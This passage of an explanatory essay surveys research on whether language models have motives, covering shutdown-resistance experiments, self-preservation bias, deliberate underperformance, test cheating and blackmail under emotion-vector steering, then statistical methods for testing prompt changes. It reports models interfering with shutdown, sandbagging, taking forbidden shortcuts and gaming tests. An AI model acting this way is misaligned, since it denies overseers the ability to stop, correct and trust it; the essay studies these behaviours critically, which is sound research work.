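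*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the model for a better measure than the length of its reasoning. For each token, researchers can read off a provisional prediction after each of the model's layers. Chen and colleagues counted the tokens for which this prediction settled only in about the last 15 percent of layers. The share of such tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, while the total number of tokens had a correlation of −0.59. Both figures overstate how well these measures would predict whether a single answer is correct, because the researchers first averaged the answers in five groups. The negative correlation also doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since hard questions can lead to both.

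### When "effort" implies a motive

With these measures, researchers can reasonably speak of a model's "effort" if they specify which quantity they mean. A model can use more tokens, revise its predictions in later layers, or come closer to its measured ability. Researchers can check each of these separately, and one can rise while another falls. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash reasoned more but performed worse at a higher effort setting.

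None of these quantities depends on how much the model values the result, which is the main difference between effort in this sense and motivation. Everitt and colleagues draw on a distinction from psychology between habits, which are relatively insensitive to the value of an outcome, and goal-directed behaviour, which changes with it. But their formula would give the same score to a model that measures blocks carefully out of something like habit and to one that does so because it wants a tall tower.

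Researchers could test the motivational explanation by combining the block tasks with the preferred and dispreferred outcomes from Zhou and Ackerman's experiment, which made no difference to writing there. Tower height can be measured directly, so no other model would have to judge the quality of the work. The motivational explanation predicts that a model would take more useful measurements and build taller towers for outcomes it prefers, so the results could count for or against it.

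Behaviour might still not show whether the motive belonged to the model or to a character it was playing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore recommends studying a model's internal representations as well as its actions. For the block tasks, researchers would look for a representation of the outcome's value and check whether altering it changes how carefully the model measures.

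## Refusing to shut down: self-preservation or unclear instructions

The models in the effort experiments often stopped too soon. In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, reported the opposite problem. It gave models simple maths problems and told them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of 100 runs (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*).

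o3 may have resisted shutdown because it wanted to survive, or because it was choosing between two instructions. The prompt told it to allow the shutdown but also to complete the problems, which it couldn't do after a shutdown. Stating in the prompt which instruction takes priority can help decide between these explanations. A model that was merely unsure should then comply, while a model with a strong drive to survive should still resist.

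### Stating which instruction comes first

Schlatter and colleagues told the models to "allow yourself to be shut down". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then complied every time, but three OpenAI models still sometimes interfered. However, the instruction was incomplete because it didn't mention the unfinished problems.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind filled that gap in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

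| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice only | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, with the shutdown after the model submits its answers | 100% |

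The first figure is less alarming than it looks because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything but immediate compliance as a failure, including saving results or submitting answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful interference. In the version behind the first figure, the model also had no instruction to accept the shutdown.

The last two rows are the most direct evidence about self-preservation. The warning about being wiped should provoke a survival drive if anything does. Moving the shutdown to the end removes the conflict with the task, but the model still gets shut down. The model complied every time in both versions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 percent, because a rate of 0.3 percent would produce at least one failure about 95 percent of the time. That limit applies only to this test and this wording.

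A prompt adjusted until one model complies may not work on others, so Rajamanoharan and Nanda also tried theirs on o3 and o4-mini. Neither resisted in 500 runs. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a small independent check on o4-mini using Palisade's code. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with wording based on Google DeepMind's. If the true rate had stayed at 15 percent, the chance of seeing no resistance would have been 0.85¹⁰⁰, or about one in 11 million.

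The successful wording, however, both stated the priority and told the model how to comply, which was to keep requesting the next problem. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, apparently as a way of accepting the shutdown, so some of the failures in the second row may have been attempts to obey. That is still a problem of unclear instructions, but the results don't show how much each clarification helped.

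Gemini's reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 89 percent of the cases where it failed to comply despite the advance instruction. In the discussion below the post, one of its authors compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might look for a way around that rule without being afraid of dying.

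### Models that still resisted

Palisade tested clearer wording itself and found that it didn't always work. Codex-mini, an OpenAI model for programming, still interfered in 47 percent of runs when the prompt told it to accept a shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". In Rajamanoharan and Nanda's own test, Palisade's wordings also worked less well than Google DeepMind's.

A later Palisade paper covered thirteen models. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs when the prompt didn't tell them to comply. An instruction to comply lowered the rate to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept the shutdown even if it interfered with the task lowered its rate only to 67 percent. When the prompt added that this instruction took priority over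 "literally any other instruction", the rate fell to 2 percent.

Ambiguous instructions explain the results for o3 and GPT-5 well. They explain Grok 4's results less convincingly, because the second wording supplied the missing information about unfinished tasks and hardly changed the outcome. The final wording was more forceful as well as clearer, so it may have worked by outweighing a tendency to finish the task rather than by removing ambiguity.

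Palisade offers a similar explanation. According to Futurism, it suspects that training teaches models to prioritise completing tasks over following instructions carefully, and its *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that "go hard" at tasks. Palisade and Google DeepMind agree that the unfinished task matters a great deal. They disagree more about whether clear instructions are enough to stop the behaviour.

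A reader of Palisade's post tested the idea about training by rewriting the prompt to resemble a training exercise. The new prompt offered the model points for the task or, if a shutdown notice arrived, for shutting down. With this prompt, o3, o4-mini and codex-mini each resisted shutdown in at most 1 of 100 runs. This is further evidence against a strong survival drive, but offering points for shutting down gives the model a new goal as well as a clearer instruction.

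Two of Palisade's other results are hard to explain by ambiguity alone. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, yet resistance increased when the instruction to allow shutdown moved from the user's message to the developer's. o4-mini also interfered more than twice as often at a higher reasoning setting, although we might expect more reasoning to help a model interpret unclear instructions. More reasoning could also make the model more likely to treat the task as a puzzle.

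Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026) describes a language model controlling a robot dog on patrol. After seeing a person press the shutdown button, the model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown reduced this in simulation but didn't eliminate it. As with Grok 4, the remaining resistance shows that the instructions were insufficient, but it doesn't show that the model wanted to survive.

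### The effect of "you will never run again"

Schlatter and colleagues tested for a survival motive by warning models that the computer held their only copy and that, after a shutdown, "you will never run again". Every model they tested resisted substantially more. This is the best evidence for self-preservation in these experiments, because the warning makes the shutdown worse for the model without changing the task or the order of the instructions.

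But it is also a dramatic thing to tell an AI. Schlatter and colleagues think the models probably inferred that the situation was fictional. In that case, the character explanation would fit, since AIs in stories often resist being shut down. According to Futurism, Palisade replies that fiction can't be the whole explanation, because models also resist when the prompt makes clear that only their computer environment will be turned off. But that resistance also counts against self-preservation, since the model itself isn't in danger.

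The warning about being wiped had no effect in the Google DeepMind test, where the instructions made the priority explicit. The two results are compatible if models have a weak preference for staying on that affects their behavior only when the priority is unclear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results don't rule out such a preference. The reader who rewrote Palisade's prompt also found at most 2 cases of resistance in 100 runs after adding a line much like "you will never run again".

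A useful control would be an equally dramatic warning that someone else would lose something, such as a warning that the computer holds the only copy of the user's family photographs. If resistance rose just as much, self-preservation wouldn't be needed to explain the increase. Behaviour alone also can't show whether an internal state, such as a representation of desperation, contributed.

### Later tests with other tasks

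In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks instead of maths problems. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules. In two tasks, the shortcut kept a computer or a training run going past its planned shutdown. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. The table shows how this rate varied with the situation.

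| Situation | Runs with a shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, ordinary stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes with existential framing | 3 |
| Vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

Vague rules led to more shortcuts, as we would expect if unclear instructions were the cause. But the largest increase came when the rule was clear and breaking it was the only way to finish, which a tendency to complete tasks can explain and unclear instructions can't. Raising the stakes made no difference, though shortcuts were so rare that the experiment could have missed a small effect. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for two thirds of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

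Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study at the UK AI Security Institute, *Propensity Inference*, with 23 models and more than 600,000 runs. They varied twelve features of scenarios in which a model could act against people's wishes, for instance by suppressing a message that recommended discontinuing the model. A conflict between the model's goals and those of the people in the scenario usually increased such behaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects. Whether the action would work made little difference, although it should matter if a model is trying to save itself. They caution that their prompts conveyed this feature more subtly than the threats.

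The institute's summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, takes the results as support for the view that earlier cases partly reflected genuine misalignment, meaning that models acted on aims that conflicted with people's. The paper is more careful and does not call the behaviour "misaligned". In one scenario, recent Claude models were much more likely to fail to send an urgent email when there was a goal conflict, but often because they had stopped to ask the user for clarification.

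Järviniemi and colleagues also warn about circular analysis, a form of the selection problem that inflated EmotionPrompt's gains. If researchers adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat didn't matter. The reverse can happen when researchers search for wording that removes a behaviour, so it was useful to try Google DeepMind's wording on o3 and o4-mini.

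Another approach is to vary the role the model is given. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were either a system facing replacement or its proposed successor, then asked whether to make the switch. They gave the same performance figures in both roles and counted a case as self-preservation when the model argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for replacing it in the second. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios, including GPT-5.2 at 61 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 3.5 percent.

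Clearer priorities can't easily explain this bias, but "self-preservation" may be the wrong name for it. The same model defends the old system or argues for scrapping it depending on the role in the prompt, as a lawyer would after switching clients. The results fit the character explanation better than a drive of the model's own. A University of California study covered by Fortune in 2026 also found that models may act to keep other models running, so concern for their own survival can't be the only cause of such behaviour.

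Clarifying the user's wishes had a large effect in a related test. In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Kroiz, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined a scenario in which models scoring above 50 percent on arithmetic would not be deployed and would have to unlearn some of what they knew. DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly in 60.5 percent of runs. The prompt said the researchers wanted to find out whether the model could be deployed, and R1's reasoning suggested that it often took this as a request for a low score. After changes meant to clarify the request, R1's rate fell to 4.2 percent, and o3's fell from 31.6 percent to zero.

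Those changes did more than clarify the instructions. One version told models to ignore the passage about the consequences, and another moved it to a list of past edits. Either change might have led a model that cared about deployment to pay less attention to the threat. In a discussion of the companion post, *Why did my model do that?*, the researchers also say they are less confident about o3 because they couldn't read its full reasoning.

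### An innocent cause can still do harm

Rajamanoharan and Nanda distinguish between accidents, in which nobody intended the harm, and misalignment, in which the model pursues its own goals. They see the shutdown results mainly as evidence of accidents. Better instructions can fix a misunderstanding but may not restrain a model that has its own goals. The distinction matters less when someone urgently needs to turn a machine off. Users also can't foresee every conflict between their instructions, and Google DeepMind doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere.

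Some readers of the post argued that the distinction matters less than it seems, because staying on is useful for almost any goal. A model could therefore resist shutdown in many tasks without valuing its survival. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to seek some of the same things. One of the authors replied that a goal from the prompt is much safer than one the model carries between conversations, because the prompt can also include an instruction that shutdown takes priority. The reply is persuasive for models that reliably follow such an instruction, but Grok 4 didn't always follow it.

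Thorstad argues that the evidence is still far too weak to show that future models would resist shutdown when resisting would cause a catastrophe. Palisade's maths test involved no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one model.

In October 2026, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported that an internal OpenAI model, working as a research assistant rather than being tested, had read that a system update would shut it down. The model considered a way to restart itself but decided against it, then saved handover notes and warned the researchers about the interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said this wasn't misalignment in itself, but that a model preparing for its own shutdown could make other incidents more serious. A conscientious assistant might make the same preparations to protect its work, but they would be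 just as useful to a model that people needed to stop.

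## Emotion representations inside Claude

Researchers can look for motives inside a model as well as in its behaviour. The most detailed attempt, Sofroniew and colleagues' study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also the strongest case for describing a model in psychological terms, because it tests causes inside the model.

### From stories to vectors

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use to predict what comes next. A direction in this space, called a vector, can correspond to a concept. The further the activations extend in that direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept.

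To find vectors for emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character experienced each one. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 in all. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting at the 50th token, when the emotion should be clear. For each emotion e, they calculated

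vₑ = average activations for e − average activations across all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common. Because every emotion had the same topics, differences between topics should largely cancel out too.

Some differences unrelated to emotion remained. The team therefore ran emotionally neutral conversations through the model and found the main directions in which its activations varied, taking enough of them to account for half the variation. They then removed those directions from each emotion vector:

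cleaned vₑ = vₑ − Σ (vₑ · uₖ) uₖ

Each uₖ is one of the neutral directions, with length 1, and vₑ · uₖ measures how far the emotion vector extends along it. For an invented example with two numbers instead of thousands, suppose stories about desperation average (5, 4) and all the stories average (2, 3). The raw vector is the difference, (3, 1). If neutral text varies mainly in the second number, the cleaned vector is (3, 0).

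In documents unrelated to the stories, the vectors were most active on passages about the matching emotion. But they could have been responding only to emotional words, so Sofroniew and colleagues also used prompts that differed only in a number. In one set, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller. As the dose rose from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*.

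In a similar prompt, the user felt great and asked for more Tylenol. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams made the "terrified" vector more active, but only in later layers, after the model had combined the number with the rest of the sentence. The vector was responding to what the dose meant rather than to the user's tone, since the user expressed no fear. This doesn't require a motive, because even a model without one would have to recognise the danger to predict a sensible reply.

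### Steering preferences

To see whether the vectors were related to Claude's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote a list of 64 activities and had the model choose one from each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. From the choices, they calculated an Elo score for each activity, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

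They also measured each vector's activation while the model read about each activity. Activation of the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activation of the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

These correlations don't show that the vectors affect choices, so the team steered the model by adding a vector to its activations while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that leads another by d points has a

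1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

chance of being the model's choice. A gain of 212 points would therefore turn an even choice into a 77 percent chance, and a loss of 303 points would turn it into a 15 percent chance. The team steered with 35 vectors in all, and the effect of each on preference closely followed its original correlation with preference (r = 0.85).

Steering may have worked here by making an activity seem more pleasant, as a more attractive description would. It changed which option the model chose but not how hard the model worked. Offering models outcomes they prefer as a reward for better writing has not improved their work either.

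### Cheating and blackmail

Steering also changed more serious behaviour, including cheating on programming tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model tasks whose tests it couldn't pass honestly. As they strengthened the "desperate" representation, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent to about 70 percent, while strengthening "calm" lowered it.

In a staged scenario, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22 percent of the time without steering. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this to 72 percent, and steering the opposite way lowered it to zero. The released version rarely uses blackmail.

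The "desperate" vector also became active without steering. In one programming task, its activity rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the cheat passed the tests. This pattern makes it more plausible that the vector contributes to cheating in ordinary use, but its activity could also rise in response to failure without causing what the model does next.

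An answer that sounds calm may still be influenced by a representation of desperation. When the team steered the model away from "calm", it cheated with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Steering it towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but its reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical.

### What "functional emotions" means

Sofroniew and colleagues take these results as evidence that Claude has functional emotions, but they don't claim that it feels anything. In their account, the behaviour is modelled on that of people influenced by an emotion.

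They found no persistent activity that represented the Assistant's emotional state. The emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming words, regardless of whose emotion it is. When Claude writes a story, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to the Assistant's afterwards. Claude could still track an emotion over a conversation by referring back to its representations of earlier tokens.

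Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which they expected the reply to express a different emotion from the user's. Emotion activity at the end of the user's message was nearly unrelated to activity just before the reply (r = 0.11). The later activity predicted the reply's emotional content much better than the earlier activity did (r = 0.87). The "loving" vector became more active just before the reply in every case, even when the user had complained about a useless answer. The model therefore seems to represent what a caring assistant would express separately from what the user feels, which is good internal evidence for the character explanation.

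The vectors also come largely from pre-training. Hollowell (2026) points out in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that Anthropic's team steered the base model too and shifted its preferences. Post-training then changed how active the vectors were, increasing "broody" and "gloomy", for example, and decreasing "enthusiastic".

### Motive, concept or situation

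Two accounts of the "desperate" vector both predict the steering results. The vector might work like a motive, pushing the model towards extreme measures as desperation can push a person. Or it might represent a concept that the model uses for prediction. In that case, the model would have learned that desperate people are more likely to cheat, and would make cheating more likely whenever it represents its character as desperate.

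Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, favour the view that Claude's emotion representations are learned concepts. They argue that emotions do more than interpret a situation. Fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act. They find no such changes in Claude, partly because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. That reason is weak, since a fixed network can still process information differently depending on its activations.

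Anthropic has published a result that bears on their objection. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, that steering an early version with "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering with negative emotions such as frustration had the opposite effect. Deliberating longer is a change in processing, but a much simpler one than the changes fear produces in people.

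The result also complicates the idea that calm makes a model behave better. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) argues that the vectors may track situations rather than emotions, such as having few options left or having a clear path forward. People in stories about desperation tend to be in desperate situations, so a vector derived from the stories could represent the emotion or the situation. On this account, the "desperate" vector became less active after the successful cheat because the model had found a way forward.

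Peiris also cites an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris considers this anomalous if the vectors represent emotions, but a person would also feel satisfied with an incorrect proof they believed was right. The situational account is also flexible, because one can redescribe almost any result as a response to some situation.

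Peiris proposes deciding between the accounts by measuring the emotion vectors in episodes where the model concealed its actions. If the vectors were inactive, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misbehaviour. But their inactivity wouldn't show what they represent when they are active. It would be more informative to use stories that separate emotion from situation, such as one about someone who is serene with no way out and another about someone who is desperate despite having plenty of options.

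Experiments on open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have tested more directly whether such states work like motives. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models describe visits to two zones with meaningless names. They then had each model process the text again, steering it towards a positive or negative state only during the passages about one zone. Finally, they turned steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. The visible text was the same in every condition, so steering could affect the choice only through the model's stored activations.

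In five of the seven models, positive steering reliably made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering made it avoid the zone. But the effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit. Steering also changed the models' predictions of what someone who had never been to either zone would choose. The models seem to have stored the idea that the zone was good rather than a memory of feeling good there, which is more consistent with a concept than with a motive of the model's own.

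Berg and Kaiser found stronger evidence for a motive when they let one model, OLMo-2-32B, control its own steering. It removed negative steering more often than steering in random directions, though it didn't seek out positive steering. The model may have wanted to escape a bad state, but it could also see what it had written while steered, so it may have been correcting output that looked faulty.

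The obvious psychological explanation of a steering effect can be wrong, even when the effect is strong. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 open models that distinguished pain from fear and other negative states. It responded to harm aimed at the model but not to a user's suffering. Steering Qwen 2.5 models with this direction made them press buttons that deleted a user's photos, another model's parameters or their own in 51 to 94 percent of trials, compared with 0 to 5 percent normally.

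The models pressed the button even when they were promised no relief for doing so, so they may not have been trying to escape pain. When one of them had to choose between a harmful and a harmless deletion, it chose the harmful one 94 percent of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the steering mainly disrupted the model's avoidance of harm. Steering Claude with "desperate" could also have increased blackmail by disrupting its avoidance of harm, without giving it a motive to escape.

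### Is steering itself the cause?

Steering can push activations into states that no ordinary text would produce, so a change in behaviour might result from general damage to the model's processing. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that emotion steering also made Qwen models produce Chinese text and a Gemma model produce emoji. General damage doesn't easily explain why steering with "desperate" and "calm" vectors had opposite effects on Claude's blackmail rate, but steering with random vectors of the same strength is a better check.

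In the experiments by Berg and Kaiser and by Tagliabue and colleagues, random directions had much smaller effects than the chosen ones. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models and found a smaller difference. Accuracy at judging whether tweets were positive or negative fell 2.4 and 1.1 points more than when they removed random directions with a matched effect on the activations. On film reviews, the extra losses were 0.7 and 0.6 points and weren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Khan and colleagues say their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

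The arrangement of the vectors is the Anthropic finding that has replicated best in other models. In Claude, the main difference between the vectors correlates at 0.81 with how pleasant people find the emotions. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found peak correlations of 0.76 and 0.83 in two open models, and Hollowell found 0.72 in a base model, Gemma 2 27B.

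Hollowell also found much of this arrangement in Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed numbers that represent each token before the model processes any context. The arrangement may therefore reflect little more than the model's learned relationships between emotion words. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) cautions that the arrangement doesn't show that the model uses the vectors when it writes.

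Steering has been harder to replicate. In *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Hong repeated the preference experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, using "content" as the example of a positive emotion instead of Anthropic's "blissful".

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with preference, positive emotion | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Correlation with preference, "hostile" | −0.74 | −0.71 |
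| Change in Elo after steering, positive emotion | +212 | −4.6 |
| Change in Elo after steering, "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |

The correlations in Llama are almost the same as in Claude, but the effects of steering are tiny and in the wrong direction. Only 3 of 35 vectors moved preferences the expected way. Hong suggests that positive steering made Llama reject unsafe activities more strongly, which lowered the average. Hong notes that Llama's scores covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but that can't explain effects roughly 50 times smaller. It may also matter that Hong steered one layer, while Anthropic's team steered several. Whatever the cause, a vector can correlate with preference similarly in two models without affecting their choices similarly.

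*Gemotions*, a replication with Google's Gemma 4 31B, repeated the blackmail experiment. The blackmail rate was 86 percent without steering, 89 percent with "desperate" added, 82 percent with "calm" added and 91 percent with "calm" subtracted. These changes are in the same directions as Claude's but far smaller, perhaps partly because the rate was already high. Even the largest gap, between 82 and 91 percent, would need about 110 runs per condition to be statistically significant.

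### Do emotional prompts work through these vectors?

Steering with the "desperate" representation shows that it can increase cheating, but not that a prompt that increases cheating works through the same representation. Similarly, injecting adrenaline raises the heart rate, but that doesn't mean adrenaline is why the heart speeds up on a hot day.

A prompt works through a vector only if it changes the vector's activity and that change affects the answer. Researchers can test this by using the emotional prompt while holding the vector at the level it would have had under a plain prompt:

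effect through the vector = E[score | emotional prompt] − E[score | emotional prompt, vector held at its plain-prompt level]

If holding the vector fixed removes the prompt's effect, the effect depended on the vector. An unchanged effect would mean the prompt worked in some other way.

The size of the change in a vector's activity matters too. Suppose that steering the vector by 10 units raises cheating by 50 percentage points, and that an emotional prompt raises the vector's activity by 1 unit and cheating by 20 points. If the vector's effect is proportional to its activity, it accounts for only 5 of those 20 points. The rest could come from an instruction in the prompt or from other representations.

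In *Under Pressure*, Usman (2026) studied how follow-up messages affected both the answers and the internal state of a very small model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, on programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. After its first attempt, the model received one of eight messages, including a calm one, an urgent one and a threat. The urgent message changed the model's internal state the most relative to the calm one, but only 3 of 20 answers contained language associated with shortcuts. The "pressure" message changed it the least, yet 11 of 20 answers contained such language.

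The likely reason is that the pressure message contained the words "A narrow shortcut is acceptable". This gave the model permission to cheat, so it could have responded as it did without representing any pressure. The measure of cheating also counted phrases such as "narrow shortcut" and "visible tests", which the model could have copied from that message. Usman measured the internal changes at the end of the finished answers, so they may reflect what the model had already written rather than what caused it to write that. A steering test with four prompts moved a larger Qwen model in the expected direction and the 0.8B model in the opposite direction.

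Threats don't seem to make newer models cheat much more, though the Claude steering results might suggest they would. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, let five models play puzzle games in which they could cheat. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning made little difference to how often they cheated, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under greater pressure. The threat may not have activated a representation of desperation, or it may have done so but also made the models more cautious. Roth and colleagues studied only behaviour, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

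*Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* found that emotional wording usually has little effect on accuracy on ordinary questions, so the emotion vectors have little to explain there. They are more likely to matter where emotional wording clearly changes what a model does. For example, Llama-3.1-8B directed distressed users to crisis support instead of answering their medical questions. Holding the relevant vectors in those conversations at the levels they have when the prompt is worded plainly would show whether they caused the change.

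## How to test what a prompt change does

Suppose someone adds the sentence "My job depends on this." to 500 questions, and a model answers more of them correctly. To find out why, a tester has to show that the gain isn't due to chance, then compare the sentence with similar ones that leave out or change one element. This example and its numbers are invented, but most of the methods come from published work.

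### Establishing the effect

The questions need clear wording and answers that someone can check. Vaugrante and colleagues found punctuation problems in 10.9 percent of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a widely used test. The questions must also leave the model room to improve, so the tester first runs a pilot with the plain prompt and drops questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. The main experiment uses new answers from the model, because the tester used the pilot answers to select the questions.

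The model answers every question 10 times with the sentence and 10 times without it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against saving money by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero and asking once. Suppose a model's chances of answering various true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. At zero temperature, every chance above 50 percent becomes 100 and every chance below it becomes 0, which triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4.

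The tester then compares each question with itself. If dᵢ is the share of correct answers to question i with the sentence minus the share without it, then

effect = average of dᵢ

standard error = (standard deviation of dᵢ) / √500

Pairing the questions in this way stops differences in their difficulty from obscuring the effect. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculated how large a difference between two models had to be to reach statistical significance on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The threshold was 11 points with one answer per problem and no pairing, but typically only 2 to 4 points with pairing and many answers per problem.

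The sample size for the standard error is 500 questions, not 5,000 answers, because ten answers to one question aren't independent evidence about other questions. Paraphrases of a question aren't independent either. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, wrote six versions of most questions and treated each group of six as one unit. Miller found that ignoring such groups can make standard errors a third of their correct size.

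### How many questions and answers

The tester should settle the size of the experiment before seeing any results, since stopping as soon as the difference looks significant produces false positives. Miller gives this formula for the number of questions:

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect worth detecting, and K is the number of answers per question with each prompt. σ² is the variance of single answers to the same question, and ω² is the variance of the prompt's true effect across questions. The two z values depend on how often the tester will accept a false alarm or a missed effect.

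Suppose the tester wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point gain, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The z values are then 2.58 and 0.84. A pilot that includes both prompts suggests that σ² is 0.12 for each and ω² is 0.01, so the effect typically varies by about 10 points between questions. With 10 answers per question,

n = 3.42² × (0.01 + 0.012 + 0.012) / 0.03² ≈ 440

so 500 questions are enough. With a single answer per question, the tester would need about 3,200. More answers help only up to a point, because they reduce the σ² terms but leave ω² unchanged.

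The false-alarm rate is 1 percent instead of the usual 5 because the tester tried five appeals, including a tip and a threat, before settling on the sentence about the job. If none of them worked, five independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one "significant" result 23 percent of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests, including tests of appeals that the tester dropped.

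It isn't always obvious which tests to count. In the politeness experiment by Meincke and colleagues, the gap between "Please" and "I order" for GPT-4o-mini had a p-value of .006. They compared these two prompts six times, using two models and three definitions of a correct answer, and .006 is below the corrected threshold of .0083 for six comparisons. But it is above the threshold of .0014 for all 36 comparisons they made between prompts. The tester therefore has to list the tests in advance. *evalci* (2026) describes free software for paired comparisons with such corrections. When its developers re-analysed a public ranking of models, a third of the gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant.

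Two checks that take little effort can reveal a broken experiment. Kaplan compares a model with itself, which should give a difference of about zero, and then makes changes of known strength to see whether the test detects them. For a prompt, the tester can run the plain version twice and also run a version with an instruction known to improve the answers.

Kaplan's results also suggest testing a prompt change with the model's reasoning on and off, because the effect could depend on that setting. After training on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful, a small Qwen model behaved normally when it reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice rose.

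### Controls that separate the explanations

An effect that passes these tests still has several possible causes, because any added sentence changes many things at once. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues, 2026) shows that when several features of a text change together, estimates of what one of them does can be seriously biased. The tester should therefore write several versions of each control, so that the result is less likely to depend on one odd phrase. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that standard errors were 53 to 70 percent too small when they ignored choices such as prompt wording and the judge model.

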